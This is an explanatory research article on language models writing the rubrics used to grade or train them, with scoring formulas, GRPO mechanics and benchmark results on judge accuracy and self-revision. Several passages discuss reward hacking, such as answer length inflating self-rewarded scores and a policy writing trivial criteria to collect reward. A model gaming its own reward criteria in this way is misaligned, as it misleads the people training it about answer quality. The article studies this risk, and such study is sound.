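# Rubrics written by the same model whose outputs they grade

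## What does it mean for a model to write the rubric it is graded by?

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work, such as a student's essay. Researchers now use rubrics to score the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on tasks where no program can check the answer. Advice to a patient, for example, can be better or worse in several respects, and a rubric lists each one separately. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric to have explicit wording, an organised structure, distinct criteria, and checks that a second grader could repeat.

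Good rubrics are expensive. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, according to the survey. A developer who wants a new rubric for each of 100,000 training prompts can't afford that, so they have a model write them. This becomes a problem when that model is the same one whose answers the rubric will score, or one no more capable.

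### From criteria to a score

Each criterion is a statement that holds or fails to hold for a given answer, and each carries a weight that reflects its importance. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the two as follows:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *c* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so prompts with long and short rubrics are on the same scale. The same formula appears in *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026).

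*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists five equally weighted criteria for grading a response to a user who asks how to manage mild hypertension. Suppose the rubric's author also sorts them into the categories that Gunjal and colleagues use: essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall, an error to avoid (0.9). Two answers give the same sensible advice. Answer A is warm but tells the user which disease they have, while answer B is curt and makes no diagnosis.

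| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the symptoms the user described | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Suggests changes to diet and exercise | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends seeing a healthcare provider | 1.0 | met | met |
| Avoids a definitive diagnosis | 0.9 | not met | met |
| Has an empathetic tone | 0.3 | met | not met |
| **Score** | 3.5 in total | 2.6 / 3.5 = 0.74 | 2.9 / 3.5 = 0.83 |

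B wins, but A would have won by 0.8 to 0.6 with equal weights, so whoever sets the weights here determines which answer wins. The two most heavily weighted criteria don't separate the answers, because both answers meet them. A criterion is *discriminative* if some of the competing answers meet it and others fail it, and *saturated* if every current answer gets the same good result on it. An author could fill a rubric with criteria that are sound and relevant but saturated, and every answer would score close to 1.

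Researchers calculate the rubric score in different ways. Some rubrics give undesirable properties a negative weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) then gives an answer credit for each such property it avoids, and divides the total by the sum of the absolute weights. Gunjal and colleagues get the same effect by phrasing pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"). They also tried giving a grading model the whole list of criteria with its category labels and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the fixed sum, but the grader doesn't have to follow the weights.

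### Author, judge and policy

The example involves three roles. The *author* writes the criteria. The *judge* decides whether an answer meets them. The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model that produces the answers and, in training, learns from the scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) makes the same distinctions in its formal definition. Gunjal and colleagues used a different model for each role in their main experiments: GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote the rubrics, GPT-4o-mini judged, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was the policy. The roles don't require separate models, and since 2024 researchers have combined them in several ways.

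Researchers had models grade their own answers before having them write the rubrics. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score them out of five, then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. People wrote the criteria, a single fixed prompt that awarded points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise on every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow general instructions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% in its first version to 20.4% in its third. Its answers also more than doubled in average length, and the researchers left open whether their set-up invites reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it stands for does not. A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), added a step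 in which the model also grades its own judgements, because self-rewarding alone had stopped producing improvements after a few rounds.

In a side result, Yuan and colleagues found that their model's agreement with human rankings depended heavily on how the prompt worded the criteria. Before any self-training, the model agreed with humans on 65.1% of pairs under the five-point prompt just described, but on only 26.6% under another five-point prompt, which described quality levels instead of points to add up. All their later training raised agreement to 81.7%, a smaller change than the difference between the two prompts.

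Other researchers then let models write criteria for each prompt separately. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (July 2025) credits Cook and colleagues (2024) with the simplest method, having a model turn an instruction into a list of yes/no questions (a *checklist*). The paper's own method first collects answers of uneven quality from four small models. A larger model then lists every way an answer might fail and rates each item's importance from 0 to 100. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, this kind of checklist was judged better 56% of the time and the simpler kind 38%. In the same month, Gunjal and colleagues published a method that turns rubrics of 7 to 20 items into rewards for reinforcement learning. In both projects, the model that wrote the criteria was stronger than the policy, the model being trained. Two months later, in *Compute as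 Teacher*, the policy or a copy of it wrote the rubrics. Several 2026 methods do the same, including *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), which trains one model as both rubric writer and policy.

| Roles that share a model | Role left to someone else | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Author and policy | Judge | Li and colleagues: Qwen3-8B writes criteria and answers; Qwen3-1.7B grades |
| Author and judge | Policy | *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes and grades; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learns |
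| Judge and policy | Author | Yuan and colleagues: Llama 2 70B answers and grades; people wrote the criteria |
| All three | None | POP, a method that Chen and colleagues describe: one model acts as proposer, solver and verifier, with existing text as the source for its rubrics |

Criteria are *self-written* when the policy itself, a copy of it, or an equally capable model writes them. They are *judge-written* when a judge writes them for its own use in grading other models' answers. The literature often calls both kinds "self-generated rubrics", which causes confusion. In the setting of that name in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a judge reads an instruction, writes criteria, and uses them to choose between two answers from existing datasets. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the phrase for criteria for judging candidate answers. *Think-with-Rubrics*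 (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses it for criteria that the policy writes for the answer it is about to give.

The difference matters because the two settings test different abilities. RubricBench measures whether a model can tell what matters in a task. It is not designed to show a model its own answers, so its scores cannot show whether the criteria favour the habits of the model that wrote them. Such a bias would be a form of *self-preference*, a model's tendency to score its own answers, or those of its family, higher than their quality warrants. Self-written criteria also share the gaps in the model's knowledge. If a model has not learned that some blood-pressure drugs are unsafe in pregnancy, it will leave the warning out of both its answer and its rubric, and the answer may then get full marks. Judge-written criteria still give useful evidence because they are an easier case.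 A model that cannot write good criteria for other models' answers is unlikely to write good ones for its own.

### Degrees of sameness

"The same model" can mean several things, and the risks change with each.

The rubric and the answer are most closely tied when the model writes both in a single output. Yu and colleagues train Qwen3-8B-Base to write a rubric and then an answer that follows it, and a separate verifier grades the answer. Any update that makes the whole output more likely reinforces the rubric along with the answer.

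In the default version of *EVOLM*, Qwen3-8B uses the same weights to write criteria under one prompt and answers under another, and the criteria go to a separate judge. Training the model in either role therefore also changes the weights it uses in the other.

Using a frozen copy, whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains, further separates the rubric writer from the model being graded. Jayalath and colleagues use the policy as it stood before training. The frozen copy cannot learn to write easier criteria because its weights are never updated, but any gaps in its knowledge also remain. The current policy still has some influence over the rubric, because the frozen copy merges the policy's sampled answers into one reference answer and then derives at least five criteria from it. If all the samples shared a flaw, it could carry over into the reference answer and then into the criteria.

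A different model of equal capability shares no weights with the policy, and updates to the policy don't change it. It may still have similar gaps, since developers train many models on similar text. This makes it a good control. If the policy's criteria favour the policy's answers and the other model's criteria do not, the cause is that the policy wrote the criteria for its own answers, not its level of capability. A stronger model from the same family counts as an outside author here, as when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes criteria for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

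### How a score becomes a training signal

Most of the training methods in this literature use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. With a rubric, one training step runs like this:

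1. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, 8 in those of Li and colleagues).
2. The author supplies a rubric for that prompt, either now or in advance.
3. The judge checks every answer against the criteria, and the score formula turns its verdicts into one reward per answer.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer its *advantage*.
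5. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, within limits on how far the policy may move at once.

In symbols, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The policy moves towards the best answer and away from the worst. If all four answers get the same score, whether 1.0, 0.6 or 0, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards.

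This happens often enough to slow training. In the mathematics runs that *DAPO* (2025) describes, the number of prompts the policy solved on every attempt kept growing, and those prompts stopped contributing to the learning signal. *DAPO* fixed this by sampling until each batch held only prompts with a mix of right and wrong answers. This was the last of several changes, and it raised the model's score from 42 to 50 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Methods that learn from pairs of answers also discard ties. Yuan and colleagues drop pairs with equal scores, and the checklist method keeps only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion.

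Adding a sixth criterion that all four answers meet raises the scores in the example to 0.83, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.50 but leaves the advantages unchanged. So long as every answer in the group is graded by the same rubric, the policy gains nothing from an easy criterion, and a rubric made up entirely of easy criteria only stops learning on that prompt. This no longer holds when each output has its own rubric, as in *Think-with-Rubrics*. An output with easy criteria can then outscore the others in its group, and the update reinforces the easy criteria together with the answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could produce a few trivial items to collect the reward.

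Saturation also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. If four answers all deserve 1.0 and the judge wrongly fails one of them on one criterion out of five, the rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8. The misjudged answer gets an advantage of −1.73, which is more negative than the worst answer's advantage in the example above and is due entirely to the judge's error.

Having a model write the rubric for its own answers raises two questions. The first is whether its criteria give higher scores to better answers or mainly to the kind of answers it already writes. The second is whether training makes the criteria less reliable once the model's reward depends on criteria that it, or a copy of it, has written. A good answer to the first does not settle the second, since a model might write sound criteria before training and empty ones after a few hundred updates.

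## Does a judge grade more accurately after writing its own criteria?

Researchers usually test whether a model's criteria are informative by having it grade the same answers with and without them. The judge is given a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Researchers then count how often its choice matches a label, which comes from either people's preferences or a known correct solution. A judge that guessed at random would match the label 50% of the time.

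### Why criteria might not help

In theory, criteria that a judge writes for itself shouldn't help at all. Let *x* be the prompt, *A* and *B* the two answers, and *L* the label that says which is better. The judge writes its rubric *R* from *x*, sometimes after reading *A* and *B*. Nothing else goes into the rubric except the judge's fixed weights and some random sampling, so

$$I(L;R\mid x,A,B)=0$$

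The left-hand side is the mutual information between label and rubric, or how much *R* reduces uncertainty about *L* for someone who already has the prompt and both answers. It is zero because *R* is only a reworking of material the judge already had, and by the data processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information they contain about something else. A judge that drew every possible conclusion from the prompt and the answers would be just as accurate without *R*. The argument doesn't apply to human criteria, because the people who write them may know things that the model doesn't.

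Real judges fall well short of this ideal. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but someone who has only the product may never find them, and would learn a lot from seeing them written down. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines information relative to an observer with limited computing power, and under this definition computation can create information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a measure of what such an observer can learn from data. A judge's own criteria could then help in three ways, which lead to different predictions.

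Writing a rubric might help only because it adds computation before the model grades, since models often answer better after reasoning at length. If so, other reasoning of the same length should help as much as a rubric, and sampling more rubrics should help further.

Writing a rubric might also bring out relevant knowledge that a model would otherwise leave unused. A model may have learned that elderly people on a walking tour need rest breaks but not apply this when comparing two itineraries. If so, accuracy should improve most on prompts with unstated requirements, and the model's criteria should resemble an expert's.

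Finally, a rubric might replace a hard judgement with several easier ones. That should help on tasks made up of separate requirements, whoever writes the criteria, but it should help less, or do harm, when an answer's quality depends on how its parts fit together.

Writing its own criteria can make a judge less accurate. The argument from information theory rules this out only for an ideal judge, which would ignore a bad criterion. Researchers often instruct real judges to grade only by the rubric, and a judge that obeys ignores anything else it noticed about the answers.

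### RubricBench

Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to measure how a rubric's source affects grading. Its 1,147 pairs of answers cover chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept the ones they agreed on. Most of the final rubrics have four to six items. Seven judges then graded the pairs without criteria, with criteria they had written from the prompt alone, and with the human criteria.

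| Judge | No criteria | Own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges graded more accurately with their own criteria. Six gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points, and DeepSeek-v3.2 was an outlier with a gain of 19. Replacing a judge's own criteria with human ones added another 22 to 28 points, or 26 on average.

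Without criteria, two of the judges scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, because of how the pairs were selected. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair if the instruction made many demands, if the worse answer looked better, or if judge models made at least two reasoning errors when assessing it. An answer counted as looking better if it was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, had neater formatting, or sounded more confident. A judge that favours long and polished answers will do worse than chance on such pairs, and almost anything that makes it give less weight to polish will raise its score. More than half of DeepSeek-v3.2's gain (11.2 of the 19 points) only brings it up to chance.

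It is also unclear how much the judges reasoned when they had no criteria. The paper describes this condition as a verdict without explicit intermediate reasoning, but the prompt in its appendix instructs the judge to reason first. If the judges did not reason, reasoning of any kind might have produced some of the gain from writing criteria.

More computation did not help beyond that first step. When Zhang and colleagues sampled more rubrics for each prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with 4 rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at around 57%. Having the judges revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one point. With only two randomly chosen human criteria, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%.

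The models' rubrics left out much of what the annotators had asked for. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of prompting a model for criteria, and the results covered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The method with the best coverage starts from general criteria that people wrote. Many of the omissions concern whether the user's request can or should be met at all:

- One user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to another query language "to handle all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric requires the answer to admit this, while the model's rubric asks for particular software libraries. The judge therefore rejects the honest answer and accepts one that falsely claims to be complete.
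- Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that invents a rate of 3% wins.
- On requests that a model should refuse, the model's rubric may list the details that the user wanted, and a refusal then fails every item. With its own criteria, Gemini-3-Flash scored between 25% and 29% on the safety pairs under three prompting methods. With human criteria it scored about 90%.

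Models of this class can explain, when asked, that savings depend on an interest rate. They probably know this but don't make it a requirement, so writing a rubric does not reliably make a model use what it knows. Training may make this more reliable. *GenRubric* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models to write rubrics using only unlabelled queries, and each did better than its untrained version on all four of the paper's measures of evaluation quality.

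Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which is too strong, because a criterion can be valid even if the annotators didn't think of it. Rubrics that resemble human ones also aren't always more useful. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on human rubrics closely matched their wording, but that a model prompted with retrieved examples wrote rubrics that worked better for grading.

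In a more direct test, people graded with the models' rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, they chose the better answer 92% of the time with human criteria and 61% of the time with Gemini's. Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83% to 54% with the same switch. Since people did almost as badly with Gemini's criteria as Gemini did, most of the gap must come from the criteria rather than the judge's ability to apply them.

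### The same pairs with a different baseline

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 1,147 pairs and found no average benefit from self-written rubrics. Their five judges averaged 57.4% without criteria and 57.3% with their own. In a separate comparison, the stronger GPT-5.4 slipped from 61.1% to 60.3%. Three judges appear in both papers:

| Judge | Zhang and colleagues: none → own | Sun and colleagues: none → own |
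|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% → 46.7% | 56.1% → 51.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% → 56.4% | 55.2% → 59.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% → 58.0% | 57.9% → 60.1% |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without criteria differs by 16 points between the papers. Both nominally use the same pairs and judge, so the most likely cause is the prompt or the grading procedure. This difference is larger than the effect being studied and reverses its direction. GPT-4o-mini gains 6.5 points from its own criteria in one paper and loses 4.3 in the other. The two other judges gain a few points in both papers, so the benefit isn't purely an artefact of a weak baseline, but a rise from a score far below chance is still poor evidence that the criteria are good.

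### Results on other benchmarks

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses in accuracy. The judges compared 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which has difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and about 10,000 pairs from PPE, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers. GPT-4o scored 55.6% on JudgeBench without criteria and 42.9% with criteria it had written from the prompt alone. On PPE, its score fell from 67.1% to 55.2%. Llama 3.1-405B lost 16 points on JudgeBench and 10 on PPE.

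Some of these losses may be due to ties. In Shen and colleagues' setup, the judge checks each answer against each criterion separately and prefers an answer only if its total is higher. If both answers meet every criterion, they tie, even though a judge comparing them directly might have seen a difference.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges write principles, which play the same role as criteria, before scoring answers. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, going from 76.1% to 75.9% on a set of hard chat comparisons and from 56.0% to 55.6% on a test of instruction following. The weaker Gemma-2-27B rose from 59.1% to 64.0% on the chat comparisons but didn't improve on instruction following.

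In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models as judges that reason before deciding. They then measured how much each rubric written by the untrained version of the same model changed the judge's confidence in the correct answer. Most rubrics barely changed it. Over four benchmarks, self-written rubrics lowered the Tulu 3-based judge's average accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised the Qwen3-based judge's from 74.7% to 75.6%.

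These averages conceal large effects in both directions. Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate their quality. They then selected 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one poor one:

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu 3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

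Poor rubrics led the judges to wrong verdicts on pairs they would have judged correctly on their own. So the judges do respond to criteria, but the effects of good and bad ones roughly cancel out. The rubric ratings are partly circular, though, because GPT-5 rated a rubric in part on how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

The most favourable results outside RubricBench come from *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared six ways of writing a checklist with having no checklist, using eight judges and 885 pairs from LLMBar, a dataset that includes answers designed to mislead judges. The judges reasoned before deciding even without a checklist, so the baseline is fair. Six of the eight did worst without a checklist. But GPT-4o wrote all the checklists, so only its own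 results as a judge concern self-written criteria, and it was one of the two exceptions. It did best with one kind of checklist and worst with another. The other judges were smaller models that may have benefited from checklists written by a stronger model.

Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only when repeated verdicts from the same judge disagreed. Compared with using no checklist or using one every time, this gave a significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. It gave no significant improvement when the judges scored single answers from 1 to 5 instead of comparing two. The human scores for that task were noisy, with agreement between annotators as low as 0.35, which would make a small improvement hard to detect.

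### Why the results disagree

Whether writing criteria helps a judge depends heavily on how researchers chose the pairs. RubricBench and parts of LLMBar contain worse answers that look good, and criteria can keep a judge from choosing them. On ordinary pairs, the judge's overall impression is usually right, and criteria can make it less accurate. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% accuracy across three general benchmarks without criteria and 78.5% with its own. On ordinary chat, its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 80.7%.

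The type of task also matters. In the same experiment, GPT-OSS-120B's own criteria raised its accuracy on precise instruction following from 67.5% to 70.2%. Those prompts state requirements that a judge can check one by one. Mathematics questions have few separate requirements, and a judge that doesn't know the solution can't write the one criterion that matters. Furuhashi and colleagues addressed this by telling GPT-4o to consider possible answers while writing the checklist. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, GPT-4o then wrote a criterion about whether the response gives 4x + 5. With the basic prompt, its criterion was whether the response applies the power rule correctly. The more specific criterion is better because GPT-4o has used extra computation to solve the problem first. If its solution is wrong, the rubric will reward the same error.

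Splitting a judgement into parts does not always make it more accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) used matched prompts to compare two ways of judging how far a reference supports an answer, either checking each claim separately or applying a rubric to the whole answer. On one dataset, judging the whole answer was 7 to 15.5 points more accurate for all four judges, mainly because it handled partly supported answers better. It was 2 to 7 points more accurate on a second dataset, but 1 to 6 points less accurate on a third. Chen and colleagues credit a single-author paper by Zhang (2026), not the RubricBench paper, with a reason why splitting can reduce accuracy: a judge that examines an answer piece by piece can miss what the whole answer leaves out.

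The grading procedure can also lose information. Most rubric methods score each answer separately on each criterion, but *CriterAlign* (2026) points out that a preference depends on which answer meets a criterion better. If two essays both have "a clear structure" but one is much clearer, a yes/no item records a tie.

Finally, the experiments differ in what the rubric's author sees before writing. An author who has only the prompt must guess where answers will differ, and tends to list general virtues that most competent answers share. When Shen and colleagues let the author read eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 42.9% to 66.8%. In their three other combinations of judge and benchmark, the samples raised accuracy, but it remained 1 to 2.4 points below the score without criteria. In Kawabata and Sugawara's formal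 set-up, the author receives both of the answers it is writing criteria for, yet its rubrics had little effect on average. An author who reads the answers first may also form a preference and then write criteria to justify it, which is why Zhang and colleagues did not show their annotators the answers.

### Where better criteria get their information

Three of these papers also propose methods that make a model's criteria much more useful, and all three methods use information from outside the judge.

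Shen and colleagues' method, recursive rubric decomposition, starts with criteria based on the eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the method splits it into narrower ones. It discards criteria that duplicate others or that favour answers from the small Llama3-8B over answers from GPT-4o. It repeats these steps until it has rejected 15 proposals, by which time a typical rubric has grown from about 7 items to 20. The resulting rubrics raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 73.3%, almost 18 points above its score without criteria.

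The justification is a bound on how often a weighted rubric picks the wrong answer. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{error})\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

Here *w* holds the weights and *μ* holds each criterion's edge, which is how strongly its verdicts favour the better answer. The matrix Σ describes how much the criteria's errors vary and how correlated they are. The bound assumes that every edge is positive, which is false when a generic criterion favours the longer but worse answer.

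The formula also suggests why sampling more rubrics did so little on RubricBench. Suppose that *m* criteria have equal weights, equal edges μ and the same error variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The fraction in the exponent becomes

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the criteria's errors are independent (ρ = 0), going from 4 criteria to 32 makes the effective number of independent criteria eight times larger. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ = 0.5, that number rises only from 1.6 to 1.94. Criteria written by one model are likely to share blind spots, so 32 of them may grade little more accurately than 4.

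Much of the improvement from recursive decomposition depends on the other model's answers. The best version of the method reached 72.4% when all the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 62.3% when they all came from GPT-4o itself. The 62.3% is still almost 7 points above GPT-4o's score without criteria, so a model can benefit from its own samples. However, even this version relied on the outside assumption that GPT-4o's answers are better than Llama3-8B's.

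Kawabata and Sugawara used about 5,000 preference-labelled pairs to find out which rubrics help. For each pair, they sampled 16 rubrics and measured whether each one moved the model towards or away from the labelled answer. They trained the rubric writer to produce the helpful kind, and trained the judge to identify misleading rubrics and grade without them. Average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu 3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3. On one of the benchmarks, the original judges stayed about 2 points behind even when they took a majority vote that used as many tokens, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Learning when to reject a rubric contributed more than learning to write better ones. In a stress test where nine out of ten rubrics were poor, the trained Qwen3 judge scored 70%, against 52% for the judge that had not learned to reject them.

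Sun and colleagues went furthest towards closing the gap with human criteria. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, doesn't write new criteria for each prompt. It builds a bank of about 1,000 from some 36,600 labelled pairs in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, by showing a model the preferred and rejected answers and asking what tells them apart. It then concentrates on pairs that the current bank gets wrong or barely right, and adds criteria for those. To compare answers *A* and *B*, it computes

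$$F=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,A,B)$$

where α picks the criteria relevant to the prompt, *w* is each criterion's learned weight, and *z* is positive if *A* does better on that criterion and negative if *B* does. The judge gives a pass or fail to each answer and also says which is better, so a criterion can still separate two answers that both pass.

With six criteria from the bank per prompt, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% with its own criteria and 83.1% with human ones. Asking what makes a good response, instead of what distinguishes the two answers, lowered the bank's score to 73.5%. Giving the selected criteria equal weights lowered it to 64.3%, so much of the benefit comes from how the criteria are weighted. The 82.8% probably overstates the method's accuracy, because RubricBench draws some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training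 examples whose text overlapped with the benchmarks, but the bank may still reflect the preferences of the same group of annotators. On the three general benchmarks, the judge scored 87.2% with the bank's criteria, almost the same as without any criteria.

Two other results fit this pattern. When Liu and colleagues kept only the GPT-4o principles that had led to correct verdicts, GPT-4o's accuracy on the chat comparisons rose to 77.8% and Gemma-2-27B's to 68.0%. This filtering requires the correct answers, so it can't be used for grading, but it indicates that GPT-4o sometimes writes good principles and can't identify them. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) studied exam questions with official marking schemes. Small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones as long as they had the scheme, and nearly all of the scheme's value came from the official answer it contained.

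For a judge that already reasons before it decides, writing criteria from the prompt alone is more likely to shift accuracy a few points up or down than to improve it reliably, and in some set-ups it lowers accuracy by 10 points or more. The criteria contain some useful information, especially for checking explicit instructions and for judging answers that look better than they are, but the judge can't easily separate it from the rest. These experiments measure only how useful the criteria are. They don't measure self-preference, since even when GPT-4o graded its own work on JudgeBench, it had written both answers in each pair.

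## Can a model improve an answer by checking it against its own checklist?

A model can also use a checklist to improve its own answer before returning it, without any training. The criteria may not need to be as good for this as for grading, because a judge has to decide which of two answers is better overall, while a model revising a draft only has to find something wrong with it.

*TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook and colleagues, 2024) introduced TICK, a simple method for evaluating answers with a checklist. In the self-applied version, STICK, the model checks its own answers. Cook and colleagues reported gains from using it to revise a draft and to choose the best of several answers. The survey by Chen and colleagues groups later methods under these two uses.

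### The procedure

1. The model writes a checklist from the prompt. Sun and colleagues used a typical instruction for this step. It tells the model to identify the task and its stated constraints, outline what a strong answer needs and how answers are likely to fail, and then write four to seven questions that a grader can check independently.
2. The model answers the prompt.
3. In a separate call, the model marks each item as met or failed and gives a reason.
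4. The model receives its draft and the failed items and writes a new version. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until every item passes or it runs out of rounds, and keeps the version with the highest score.

Instead of revising one answer, the model can write several in step 2, mark each against the checklist, and return the one that meets the most items. This is called best-of-N selection.

Revision repairs a fault in the draft only if the checklist has an item that covers it, the model marks that item as failed, and the new version fixes it:

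$$P(\text{repaired})=P(\text{listed})\times P(\text{noticed}\mid\text{listed})\times P(\text{fixed}\mid\text{noticed})$$

If each factor is 0.8, the model repairs only about half of its faults. The formula doesn't count new faults that the revision introduces. A better checklist would help when the first factor is low, because the model doesn't know what to check. No checklist will raise a low last factor, since the model can't do what the item requires.

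### RefineBench

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that help to separate these factors. Its benchmark has 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities, from sources such as the California bar exam and South Korean university essay tests. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no items. Models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers then reviewed and revised them. Experts with PhDs judged 96% of a sample of 854 items appropriate.

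A model answers a problem and then has up to four chances to revise. GPT-4.1 marks every version, and a version passes only if it meets every item. The model gets one of three levels of help:

- **No help.** The prompt tells the model to keep refining its answer if it sees room for improvement, and otherwise to stop.
- **Checklist.** The model sees all the criteria but not which ones it has failed.
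- **Failed items.** After each version, the model receives the items that GPT-4.1 marked as failed, reworded as instructions.

Lee and colleagues tested 34 models both without help and with the failed items. They also tested two of these models with the checklist. The table gives the share of problems passed.

| Model | First answer | Final answer, no help | Final answer, checklist | Final answer, failed items |
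|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

Models that had to find their own faults hardly improved. Across all 34 models, changes in score ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18.7% to 20.8%, while GPT-4.1 fell from 23.4% to 21.8%.

Some revisions made answers worse. The share of individual items that DeepSeek-R1 met fell from 44.8% to 34.5% over the five versions. Between its second and third versions, 19% of items went from met to failed, and 8% went from failed to met. Its reasoning also became 70% shorter after the first answer. In an example from the paper, the model tried several approaches at first, but its later reasoning mostly confirmed that its existing solution was fine.

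Supplying the checklist sets the first factor in the formula to 1, and supplying the failed items sets the second to 1 as well. Gemini scores 44.5 points higher with the checklist than when revising without help, and another 18.9 points higher when also told which items failed. It still can't fix about 5% of problems. Llama gains almost as much from the checklist (43.6 points) but leaves 30% of problems unfixed even when told which items failed. Not knowing what to check is therefore a large obstacle for both models, and Llama also has trouble making the repairs. Smaller models have more trouble. Llama 3.1-8B passed only 30% of problems even when told what it had failed.

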